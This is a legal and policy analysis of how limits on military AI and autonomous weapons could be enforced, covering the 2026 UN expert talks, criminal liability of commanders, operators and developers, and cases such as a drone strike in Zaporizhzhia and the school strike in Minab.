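# Enforcing limits on military AI: criminal liability, licensing, development bans, export controls and treaty verification

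## Limits on military AI and who would have to obey them

Military AI is any artificial intelligence that armed forces use. Much of it has no direct connection to weapons, such as a program that forecasts when a helicopter gearbox will wear out. The argument over limits mostly concerns two kinds of system. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The Israeli-made Harpy is an old example. A crew launches it towards an area, where it circles until it detects a radar signal and dives on the source. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for a human who makes the final decision. The Israeli army has used one called the Gospel in Gaza. It suggests buildings to strike, and an analyst can accept or reject them.

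Governments, lawyers and campaigners have proposed limits on military AI and several ways to enforce them: criminal trials, licences, bans on development or on particular companies, export controls, and inspection under a treaty. These methods apply to different people and require different kinds of proof, so it helps to know first what a limit would cover and who would have to obey it.

### When a software setting makes a weapon autonomous

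The same small drone can often be used as either a remote-controlled or an autonomous weapon. An attack drone with a camera, a radio link and an onboard processor can have three modes. In the first, a pilot watches the video and steers until impact. In the second, the pilot still chooses the target by marking a vehicle on the screen, but the software flies the last stretch alone, which helps when jamming cuts the radio. In the third, the crew draws a box on a map, sets the target type to "armoured vehicle" and launches the drone, which searches the box, picks a vehicle and hits it. The weapon selects its own target only in the third mode, and the difference lies in the program or in one line of a configuration file. The airframe, camera and warhead are the same in all three.

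Government experts meeting at the UN in Geneva adopted a capability-based definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems in September 2026. Paragraph 25 of their report, quoted by the lawyer Aurel Sari in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. That day, according to the UN's automatic transcript, the group's Chair stated for the record that states should apply the definition based on what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose or primary function. On that reading, a drone with a mode that can do this counts as autonomous even if its crew only ever flies it by hand.

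The Chair also distinguished between cases where the people planning or carrying out an attack pick a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation, and cases where they name a class of target and leave the system to find members of it. In the second case, the system stays within the definition. The difference is roughly that between the drone's second and third modes.

Sari thinks the capability test may cover much more than drones. Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" components, which excluded things a weapon can do without, such as the weather station that sends data to a missile battery. Under the adopted wording, a sensor or an analytical program could count as part of an autonomous weapon merely because it may supply data to one. States might then have to give it the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the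 Geneva Conventions, requires for new weapons. Sari is unsure whether anyone intended this. The same problem arises for decision-support systems, since a program that ranks targets for an analyst could later send the same list directly to a launcher. It is harder still to decide whether the drone is "capable" of selecting targets when it lacks the software to do so but could download it. An inspector would struggle to tell, because a crew can change the software in minutes without visibly altering the drone.

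### From the chip to the strike

Six kinds of actor stand behind a strike by such a drone, and a rule could address any of them.

| Actor | What the actor decides | Rules that could apply |
|---|---|---|
| State | Whether to buy and field the weapon, and on what terms | Treaties, its own laws and military regulations |
| Commander | Where and when to use it, and in which mode | Criminal law, military orders |
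| Operator | Whether to launch, mark a target or approve one | Criminal law, military orders |
| Weapons maker | Which modes exist, and whether a user can unlock them | Licences, development bans, export controls, civil claims |
| Lab that trained the model | What the model can do, who may use it and for what | Licences, contract terms, exclusion from government work |
| Chip supplier | Who gets the processors that train and run the model | Export controls |

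Actors lower in the table know less about how the weapon is used. An operator may see the target on a screen, while a chip supplier may not know that its processor went into a weapon. There are also fewer actors to watch lower in the table, from thousands of operators in a large army down to a handful of firms that design the most advanced AI chips. Criminal liability usually depends on what the accused intended or knew, so it fits commanders and operators best. Export controls can work on a supplier who knows nothing about any particular strike.

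One company can also hold several of these positions. A drone maker may train its own targeting model. A frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) may sell to an army directly or through a contractor. It may also publish a model for anyone to download, and it then has no customer to supervise.

The state is in an even odder position, because it employs the commander, buys from the maker and writes the rules for everyone. Its power as a buyer is easy to overlook. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, in a briefing note on the website of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, points out that during procurement armed forces carry out legal reviews and specify how humans and machines will interact. A ministry that wants a drone without the third mode can require that in the contract.

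### Two distinctions

Licences, development bans and export controls apply before harm occurs and can keep a system from reaching the battlefield. For them to work, somebody has to define what is forbidden in advance and notice when a firm is building it. Treaty verification, the means by which parties check that the others are keeping an agreement, also takes place mainly before harm. Prosecution and claims for damages come afterwards. A court can examine what actually happened, so lawmakers have to predict somewhat less, but the court needs evidence and an accused person within its reach. The threat of a trial may also deter people beforehand if they believe the trial would take place.

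The other distinction is between limits that a state puts on private firms and limits that it accepts on its own forces. A state can use courts and customs officers to enforce limits on firms, but it has only its own chain of command to enforce limits on its forces. Whoever wrote those limits can also rewrite them, as the Pentagon can with its directive on autonomy in weapons. Many civilian laws also exempt the military, including the EU's AI Act, which excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. So a government can restrict what private drone makers build and still order the restricted drone from a state arsenal. States usually address this problem with a treaty, which gives other governments a legal right to complain.

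### The rules in December 2026

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The general law of war, which lawyers call international humanitarian law (IHL), applies to them as to any weapon. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and to take precautions. States have been arguing since 2014 about whether these rules are enough, in meetings of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a framework treaty to which its 128 parties can add protocols on particular weapons, such as the 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind. The parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

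In 2023 the parties told a Group of Governmental Experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Because the last four words left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, states that wanted one and states that did not could both take part. The group met for 30 formal days over three years under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

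The elements prohibit the use of certain autonomous weapons and allow the use of the rest only under conditions. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the full draft of 18 December 2025 by the experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), bars the use of systems that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering or that for some other reason cannot be used lawfully. It also bars attacks directed at civilians and any use where the attacker cannot anticipate and limit the effects as international humanitarian law requires. For everything else it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command and restrict its target types, area, duration and number of attacks. They should also prevent it from significantly changing its own mission, for instance by learning in the field, and make sure that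 someone can deactivate it in time. The draft uses firm language for the prohibitions but only "should" for these measures.

This may add little to existing law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, backed the July 2026 draft as a basis for negotiation but wanted two additions so that the text would do more than restate IHL. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restoring a rule from earlier drafts that limited the weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus may carry soldiers in the morning and schoolchildren in the afternoon, and a weapon that has classed it as a target may not detect the change. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*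 (2026), a statement to the September session, also called for a ban on targeting people but accepted that it could wait for treaty negotiations.

Some governments did not want even the existing wording to be binding. In remarks the United Nations transcribed on 4 September, Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that it created no new obligations. Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, added that each "must" applied to a state only as far as that state's existing duties went. It also said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

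### The decision of 21 November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference then had to decide what to do with the elements. Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand, Ireland, Austria and Belgium pressed hardest for a binding protocol and wanted to negotiate it within a year. Many other states were open to negotiations, though the published counts measure different things. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted over 70 governments willing to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, up from 42 a year earlier. Of these, 66 were CCW parties, according to an August briefing by the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026), just over half of the treaty's 128 parties. The campaign's later figure of 98 includes states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

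None of these totals could settle the matter, because under the consensus rule either the United States or Russia could block an agreement alone. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that IHL already covers the technology. At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate had already said that there was no convincing case for extra restrictions and that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. Accounts differ on which country blocked the agreement. Jurist names both, while Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays reporting by the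 Guardian, says an all-night session failed just before 5 a.m. over Russia's objections.

The conference gave the experts a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028. This goes further than the old task of formulating elements, and Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, called it a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted that the mandate did not clearly call for negotiating binding law. States will decide only after the drafting is over whether the result will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, so a government that opposes a treaty can take part for two years and still refuse one at the end.

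Supporters of a treaty could instead leave the CCW and negotiate among themselves, as states did over landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia told the September meeting that moving to another forum would be counterproductive. Decision-support systems fall outside the CCW talks unless they form part of an autonomous weapon, but UN members have started to discuss military AI more broadly in a new, separate forum (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026, *AI in the Military Domain*).

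### Penalties, companies and verification

The drafts by the GGE on LAWS contain very little on enforcement. The December 2025 draft requires states to "take all appropriate steps to prevent and suppress violations" by persons or on territory under their jurisdiction, and to have internal procedures for investigating incidents, but it leaves the choice of penalty, if any, to them. The GGE took the wording on violations almost unchanged from the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, but left out the duty that follows it to ensure penal sanctions for people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of the protocol.

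The draft also places no direct duties on companies. Its duties fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals. They would affect a firm only indirectly, through the instruction to take the prohibitions into account in design and development, or through a clause under which states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully. That clause was the closest the text came to a rule that applies before harm occurs. On 3 September, the day before adoption, the Chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing that appears to derive from it. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the Chair did so because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and the Chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil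 and Belgium regretted the deletion. Armenia had wanted the text to address transfers and the diversion of weapons to other users, but this was not included.

The December draft offers a voluntary exchange of practices on legal reviews as a verification measure, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. It does not provide for inspections or require states to declare what they possess. When In den Bosch presented the adopted report to the preparatory meeting, he listed a definition, the applicable law with its prohibitions and regulations, human control, risk reduction and accountability. He did not mention penalties, company duties or verification, and the accounts of the November mandate by Jurist and Bot Mutiny don't mention them either. The experts may still take them up in 2027, as the Chair said of the deleted paragraph on manufacturing. They will meet resistance at least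 on verification, because Türkiye has already put on record that nobody should read the September report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

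## Criminal liability of commanders and operators

The experts' text on autonomous weapons leaves penalties to each state, so a prosecutor charging someone over an attack by such a weapon has to rely on the existing law of war crimes. Judges developed that law in trials of people who had shot prisoners, shelled cities or run camps, and in most of those cases somebody had wanted the victims harmed. When an autonomous weapon kills people, a prosecutor may find that nobody wanted those particular victims dead, even though many people wanted the weapon launched.

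### What a prosecutor must prove

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals under a treaty, the Rome Statute. One of the war crimes in the Statute is "intentionally directing attacks" against civilians taking no direct part in the fighting. To convict, judges must find that the accused directed an attack, that civilians were its object, that it formed part of an armed conflict, and that the accused had the required state of mind, called the mental element.

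*Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* (Gaeta, 2024) points out that an attack can be a war crime under the Rome Statute even if nobody dies. Under Additional Protocol I, the same attack is a grave breach only if it causes death or serious injury, so the prosecutor must also prove that harm.

The required state of mind must accompany the criminal act. Suppose a crew launches a drone at a column of tanks and it hits a bus, killing civilians. The crew's liability depends on what they knew and intended at launch. If the video feed showed the bus while they could still have called the drone off, the prosecutor can also consider what they knew and intended then. If the drone has no radio link, the crew can't call it off, so the prosecutor can consider only their state of mind at launch.

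### How much risk is enough

Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires by default that a person act with "intent and knowledge", which for a consequence means wanting to bring it about or being aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully" instead. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) relies on the ICRC's commentary, under which "wilfully" includes recklessness, the attitude of someone who is not certain of a result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". Ordinary carelessness is not enough for a crime, though it can justify disciplinary action.

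The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the broader view in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at Sarajevo. As Gaeta reads the judgment, the attack had to be intentional, but recklessness about whether the people under attack were civilians was enough. The Elements of Crimes, which ICC judges use to interpret the Court's list of offences, requires intent on both points.

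The difference would matter to a crew that sends an area-searching drone into a district where some residents may have stayed behind. If the drone kills one of them, the likely results are these:

| What the crew thought at launch | "Wilfully" (Additional Protocol I) | Article 30 (Rome Statute) |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted to hit civilians | Guilty | Guilty |
| It was practically certain that the drone would hit civilians | Guilty | Probably guilty |
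| It saw a serious risk and accepted it | Guilty | Probably not guilty |
| It never thought about the risk | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Lawyers disagree about whether a crew that saw the risk and accepted it acted with intent. Ohlin (2016), in *The Combatant's Stance*, calls the question unsettled. Lawyers from continental Europe tend to count the conscious acceptance of a risk as a form of intent, called *dolus eventualis*, while common-law lawyers do not. Article 30 applies "unless otherwise provided", and some scholars use those words to bring in a lower standard for particular crimes. The Court's judges have leaned towards the strict reading. In the 2014 appeal of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, they took "will occur" to mean virtual certainty.

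The ICC comes closer to punishing risk-taking with the offence of launching an attack that the attacker knows will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The attacker need not be aiming at civilians. Gaeta concludes that the Court can try other indiscriminate attacks only with proof of intent to hit civilians. The Statute lists the excessive-harm offence only for wars between states, so officers who use the same drones against rebels at home face less legal risk.

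### Superiors and machines

Command responsibility makes a superior guilty of failing to prevent or punish a subordinate's crime. Crootof says the doctrine applies when a subordinate committed a crime, the superior had effective control over that person and knew or had reason to know of the crime, and the superior did not take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it. Prosecutors like the doctrine because its mental element is less demanding. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, it is enough that a military commander "should have known" of the crime, a standard close to negligence.

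According to Crootof, the law cannot hold a commander responsible for an unreliable drone by treating the drone as a subordinate, even if the commander should have known what it might do. A superior's guilt depends on a crime by someone else, and a drone cannot commit one because it does not act wilfully. The superior must also have effective control, which includes the power to punish, and nobody can punish a drone. A commander could watch the drone in real time and stop it, but that would defeat much of the purpose of making it autonomous.

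Christopher Toscano, whom Ohlin quotes, accepts that the weapon is not strictly a subordinate but argues that the commander controls it as much as any other military equipment. That may be right, but the doctrine also requires an underlying crime, which is still missing. The doctrine is more useful when the subordinate is the human operator. If a crew keeps recklessly launching drones into inhabited streets and the commander knowingly lets it continue, both may be guilty, at least where recklessness is enough to convict the crew.

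Command responsibility is hard to apply even when the subordinates are human. In 2018, appeals judges at the ICC overturned the court's first conviction on this basis, that of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba. A majority found that the trial court had misjudged whether Bemba did enough to control troops operating in another country.

### The argument that nobody is guilty

Crootof makes a careful case for what scholars call the responsibility gap. Its steps are these:

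1. A war crime requires a person who acted wilfully, meaning intentionally or recklessly.
2. An autonomous weapon can do things that neither its designers nor its users foresaw, because its software is complex and war is full of situations that nobody tested.
3. Accidents in such systems are inevitable over a long enough period, and some of them will be serious violations of international humanitarian law.
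4. In some of these accidents, no human being will have intended the harm or acted recklessly.
5. The weapon itself cannot act wilfully. It therefore commits no crime, and no superior can be guilty of failing to prevent one.

In Crootof's example, an armed robot vessel could thus sink a cruise ship without anyone being guilty of a war crime. The "responsibility gap" is narrower than the phrase suggests, because Crootof accepts that someone who programs a weapon to kill civilians is guilty, as is someone who recklessly sends a weapon that cannot tell lawful from unlawful targets into a city. In the remaining cases, Crootof thinks the state should be liable and nobody should be convicted, because criminal punishment is for wrongdoing. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, worries that once a weapon works too fast for people to supervise it, prosecutors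 may be unable to prove anyone's state of mind.

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, takes the opposite view that whoever deploys the weapon remains responsible for the results and for the checks that should come before an attack. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, objects that this approach works badly for drones that fly behind enemy lines without any contact, because nobody can verify what they detected or targeted, even afterwards.

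Gaeta supports Schmitt's side on one point, arguing that the person who uses the weapon directs the attack even if an algorithm then finds, selects and engages the target. If the weapon malfunctions and hits civilians, the attack is still that person's act, just as if an ordinary missile had gone astray. This counters the claim that the machine acted in the human's place. Gaeta accepts that it does not settle the mental element, on which Crootof's argument mainly rests.

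Ohlin finds a precedent in the trials of people who killed through organisations. An Israeli court convicted Adolf Eichmann in 1961 as the man who drove the Nazi machinery of deportation and murder, rejecting the defence that he was a cog in it. The German jurist Claus Roxin then developed a doctrine under which a person who controls an organisation can be the main perpetrator of crimes its members carry out. For the doctrine to apply, the organisation must carry out orders as a matter of course, and its members must be replaceable. They can have wide discretion over how to carry out an order, as long as the person at the top controls whether the crime happens. Ohlin argues that an autonomous weapon fits this description at least as well as a bureaucracy does, and that its freedom to pick targets does not prevent the doctrine from applying.

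Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers committing a crime "through another person", but the accused would gain little from a defence lawyer's objection that a drone is not a person. If the drone is only a thing, the commander used it as one uses a rifle and committed the crime directly.

But Ohlin's doctrine works best for a commander who wants the crime to happen, and he thinks such cases will be rare. More often, a commander will know that the weapon might hit civilians and deploy it anyway. International law has no equivalent of manslaughter, so judges must either acquit this commander or apply the same label as for someone who murders prisoners. Ordinary criminal law does have lesser offences. Gaeta mentions the example of a Tesla driver whose car, with its Autopilot on, ran a red light near Los Angeles in 2019 and killed two people. The driver had a duty to supervise the car, and a court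 convicted him and imposed probation.

None of these replies shows that somebody always intended or recklessly risked the harm, but Crootof's own claim that accidents are inevitable makes it harder to call everyone innocent. Suppose a drone mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one on one flight in a thousand. A crew that launches a single drone is hardly reckless, since every weapon sometimes fails. But a general who orders 5,000 launches should expect about five such mistakes, and the chance of none is below 1%. At that scale, harm to civilians begins to look like something that will occur in the ordinary course of events. Judges might refuse to add up launches, because the law assesses attacks one at a time. The general could also reply that artillery would have killed more people.

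Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, whom Ohlin cites, note that a commander is also on notice once the system has caused a serious violation. Sometimes users know from the start what will happen. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, whom Castellanos-Jankiewicz quotes, described how ten autonomous drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut about two years ago: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Soldiers are lawful targets, but if the crew had known that farm workers were in the same field, such a statement would be very strong evidence that they knew the attack would kill civilians.

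The gap is therefore fairly narrow where recklessness is enough to convict. It is widest for the first accident with a new weapon, and at the ICC, where a commander can probably accept a serious risk to civilians and still be acquitted.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian experts believe that nobody was steering the drones, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. About six flew together, and none sent radio signals. The experts examined a small, unencrypted commercial computer in the drone that killed the three people. It held images of the terrain along the route and code that, they said, showed what kinds of target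 the drone could recognise.

Nobody seriously disputes the deaths, but the evidence that the drone was autonomous comes from one side in the war. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, and the article has no picture of the drone that killed the civilians.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended these deaths and answers that the operators selected "a target category, not a victim". But the experts in Meduza's account believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a specific target, such as a petrol station, and that the software picks the final aiming point there, such as a propane tank. If so, a human chose the petrol station, which is a civilian object unless it contributes to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. A prosecutor could therefore charge those responsible with intentionally attacking a civilian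 object, without showing that anyone meant to kill.

The defence would presumably argue that the army used the station for fuel. The trial would then depend mostly on who filled up there, and the software would matter little. Evidence of other attacks on petrol stations might help to show that they were targeted deliberately. On 9 July the Ukrainian news agency УНН reported in *Армія рф атакувала АЗС у Запоріжжі* that a drone had hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed one person, though it is unclear whether that drone was autonomous.

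The way the three people died also makes this a weaker example of the gap than it first appears. According to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026), the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, scattering shrapnel over the area. The software failed to clear an obstacle, a mistake a human pilot might also have made, and apparently did not mistake people for a fuel tank. To convict anyone over the deaths themselves, a prosecutor would probably have to show that the attackers knew civilians would be nearby and that the expected harm was clearly excessive.

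The unencrypted computer also helps the prosecution. Castellanos-Jankiewicz is right that nobody could watch the attack, but the computer's stored route and list of target types may reveal more about the attackers' plan than an ordinary drone's wreckage would. However, the next manufacturer may well encrypt this data.

The people to charge would be the operator who entered the route, the officer who ordered the attack, and possibly the commanders in charge of testing. Ukraine says Russia has tested these drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and Ukrainians had found similar wreckage before 6 July. Commanders who received reports of earlier failures would struggle to argue that this one was unforeseeable. Meduza names no suspects, and a prosecutor would need intercepted messages, defectors or captured documents to connect the drone to particular people.

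### The school in Minab

During the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, a US strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes how Maven, a decision-support system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran a model from the AI company Anthropic. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, the model had in the Minab strike.

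The cause is in dispute. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

If Amodei's description holds for Minab, a human approved the strike, but a conviction might still be harder to get than over Zaporizhzhia. An officer who believed the building was a military site did not intend to attack a school. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it removes the mental element. Attackers have a duty to verify their targets, but the Statute does not make failure to verify itself a crime. Relying on an old file without checking it would usually be negligence.

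A prosecutor would first establish who had read the warnings that children were using the building. The officer who approved the strike was at least reckless if he or she had read them, but was not reckless if they got no further than an analyst two levels down. Decision-support software can make it more likely that information does not reach the person who needs it, because one person may hold the imagery, another may maintain the target list and a third may approve the result. Criminal law does not combine what they each knew to find that any one of them had a guilty mind.

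At a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, some officers may have had little time to question what the system proposed, even though many work in parallel. Bérénice Boutin, whose work on state responsibility Gaeta discusses, argues that operators can hardly depart from such recommendations, and focuses instead on the people who decided to use the system. A criminal court could convict those people only with evidence that they knew of problems, for instance that many of the files were out of date. The possible defendants are the officer who approved the strike, anyone who withheld a warning, and superiors who knew that the checks were failing. The public evidence is not enough to charge any of them.

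### Which courts could try them

The International Criminal Court can try nationals of its member states and anyone who commits a crime on a member's territory. About 125 states have joined. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Iran and Türkiye have not, and several of these are among the leading developers of military AI.

Ukraine joined the International Criminal Court in January 2025, so the Court can try Russians over Zaporizhzhia even though Russia never joined. In 2024 the Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians, including the former defence minister Sergei Shoigu and the chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid. Russia has surrendered none of them, and the Court does not try people in their absence. Ukrainian courts do, but they cannot imprison a person who stays in Russia. When Ukraine joined, it declared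 that for seven years it would not accept the Court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own citizens. That declaration would cover the Ukrainian crews who, as Meduza reports, are testing autonomous targeting in occupied Crimea.

The ICC has no territorial or nationality jurisdiction in the Minab case because neither Iran nor the United States is a member. Iran could accept the Court's jurisdiction by declaration, but that would expose Iranian commanders to prosecution too. The UN Security Council could refer the case, but the United States would veto it. The United States has also imposed sanctions on ICC judges and prosecutors over cases that involve American and Israeli personnel.

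The remaining option is an American court-martial, which suits the case better than the ICC in one respect, because US military law punishes dereliction of duty and manslaughter through culpable negligence. But military prosecutors rarely bring such charges over air strikes. When an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the Pentagon disciplined 16 service members but charged nobody with a crime. It said the errors were unintentional and therefore were not a war crime. After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in 2021, seven of them children, the Pentagon neither disciplined nor charged anyone.

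Armed forces investigate themselves and hold most of the evidence, much of it secret. They also have reasons to avoid such trials. They want officers to decide quickly on incomplete information, and fear that a conviction for an honest mistake would make others hesitate. Senior commanders may prefer to blame a faulty process because a trial could reveal their part in setting it up. The soldiers who do stand trial have mostly killed at close range, where intent is easier to prove. In 2013, a British court-martial convicted the marine Alexander Blackman of murdering a wounded Afghan fighter after a comrade's helmet camera had recorded the shooting. An appeal court later reduced the verdict to manslaughter.

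ICC membership does not remove the problem, because the Court cannot take a case that a state is genuinely investigating. In 2020 its prosecutor closed a preliminary examination of British forces in Iraq because she could not show that Britain had shielded anyone from justice. She had found a reasonable basis to believe that soldiers had abused and killed detainees, and Britain's special inquiry into such claims had led to no prosecutions.

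## Criminal liability of developers and suppliers under existing law

Some of the decisions behind an unlawful drone strike are made long before launch, when engineers choose what the drone will recognise as a target and a manager decides that it works well enough to deliver. *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons* (Winter, 2021) argues that criminal responsibility should shift towards developers as their decisions replace those of soldiers in the field. Many programmers are also civilians, so a prosecutor can charge them without waiting for an army to court-martial its own officers.

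No international court has yet tried a programmer over an autonomous weapon. Lawyers therefore work from the general rules on who counts as taking part in a crime, and from a few cases against businesses that supplied poison gas, chemicals, money or surveillance equipment.

### What each charge demands of a programmer

If a prosecutor could identify who wrote the target-recognition code in the Zaporizhzhia drone, the simplest charge would be that the programmer committed the crime directly, by deliberately programming the drone to attack civilians. Winter gives the example of a rogue developer inside an army who alters a weapon so that it mistakes civilians for combatants. Bo, in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, agrees that existing law clearly covers anyone who knowingly programs a weapon to commit crimes.

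Winter expects cases in which developers deliberately program a weapon to attack civilians to be very rare, because developers have nothing to gain and colleagues would notice. This reasoning holds for a lone saboteur but is less reassuring for a team whose government wants to hit civilians, since the colleagues would be writing the same code. A programmer who trained a drone to find the propane tanks at petrol stations would know from the task itself that most such targets are civilian. Even then, the prosecutor would have to show that the programmer directed the attack, and Gaeta thinks the person who uses the weapon directs it.

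The Rome Statute also covers a crime committed "through another person", whether or not that other person is guilty. Suppose a programmer secretly changes a recognition model so that it classes ambulances as armoured vehicles, and a crew launches the drone in good faith. The programmer is guilty even though the crew is innocent. Winter points out that someone can therefore still be held responsible when operators cannot check the millions of lines of code they depend on. But the programmer must want the ambulances hit or be practically certain that they will be, so a bug with the same effect is not a crime under either charge.

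Complicity suits suppliers better, because it covers people who help with someone else's crime. How much the helper must know or want depends on the court. The UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda required that the help had a substantial effect on the crime and that the accused knew it would assist. In its 1998 judgment against the Bosnian Croat commander Anto Furundžija, the Yugoslav tribunal added that the helper need not know exactly which crime would be committed, as long as the helper was aware that one of several probably would be, and one of them was.

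The Rome Statute is stricter. Article 25(3)(c) covers a person who helps "for the purpose of facilitating the commission of such a crime", including by providing the means. In 2016, ICC judges in a case about bribed witnesses said that knowing one's actions would assist the offender was not enough.

The two tests would give different results for an engineer who maintains an army's targeting software, reads credible reports that the army is using it to bomb markets, and keeps delivering updates because the contract pays well. The engineer is probably guilty under the knowledge test, but can reply under the purpose test that the purpose was to earn money. Some scholars think judges could infer the forbidden purpose from the decision to keep supplying, but the ICC has never tried a commercial supplier, so nobody knows whether they would.

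Winter thinks complicity fails for most developers even under the knowledge test, because the Yugoslav tribunal said in 1999 that an accomplice's acts must be "specifically directed" at a particular crime. The tribunal acquitted Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav army's chief of staff, on this ground in 2013, because the supplies he sent to the Bosnian Serb army also served an ordinary war effort. Less than a year later, other appeals judges at the same tribunal held that customary law contains no such requirement, which makes Winter's objection much weaker. At the ICC, however, the purpose test may give similar protection to someone who supplies a partly lawful war.

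A different part of Article 25 covers anyone who intentionally contributes to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose, knowing that the group intends to commit it. The ICC convicted the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga on this basis in 2014, partly for his role in getting weapons to the men who massacred villagers at Bogoro. An engineer who kept a death squad's drones flying could be guilty on the same basis without sharing its aims. The judges in Katanga's case required the contribution to be significant. Other judges had warned in 2011 that without some threshold, the group's landlord, grocer and cleaner would also be liable.

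But the group must intend a crime. An army that fights a lawful war carelessly has no criminal purpose for the engineer to know about. Winter tries to avoid this problem with joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine the Yugoslav tribunal developed from trials after the Second World War. In its extended form, a person who joins a criminal plan is also guilty of other members' further crimes if these were a foreseeable consequence of the plan and the person knew they were possible. Someone who joined a plan to deport an ethnic group could be guilty of murders committed during the deportation. Winter would apply this to programmers in armed forces and at defence contractors, who work closely enough with the military to count as members of the group, but not to most people who write ordinary commercial software.

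Winter accepts, however, that the original plan must itself be criminal and that developing an autonomous weapon is not. Winter describes the common purpose of military programmers as preparing to engage enemy forces, which is lawful. Extended joint criminal enterprise would therefore cover a programmer who helped with ethnic cleansing, but not one whose drone made a foreseeable mistake in an ordinary war. The ICC also does not accept this extended form of liability.

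### Code written before the war

A war crime must be connected with an armed conflict. Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack argue that developers often finish their work in peacetime, sometimes before anyone expects a war, so the law of war crimes may not cover what they did.

Bo answers that programmers may write or upgrade the software during the conflict, and that their control over the weapon begins with programming and can be said to continue until it acts. The first answer is stronger, because drone makers in the war in Ukraine often revise their software to keep up with changes in jamming and camouflage, so a prosecutor would often find a version that dates from the war. The second stretches the meaning of control, since a programmer who left the company two years ago can no longer change the weapon.

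Complicity provides a better reply than either. Only the soldier's crime must be connected with the war, and the Yugoslav tribunal accepted that an accomplice's help can come before the crime, so a delivery in peacetime can count. It is harder to prove that the developer knew enough at the time. An engineer who finishes a model in 2026 for an army that goes to war in 2028 can hardly know in 2026 which crimes that army will commit. If the engineer learns of them in 2028 and supplies nothing more, there is no later act to punish, unless a law required the engineer to withdraw the software or warn its users.

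### Unpredictable software and divided work

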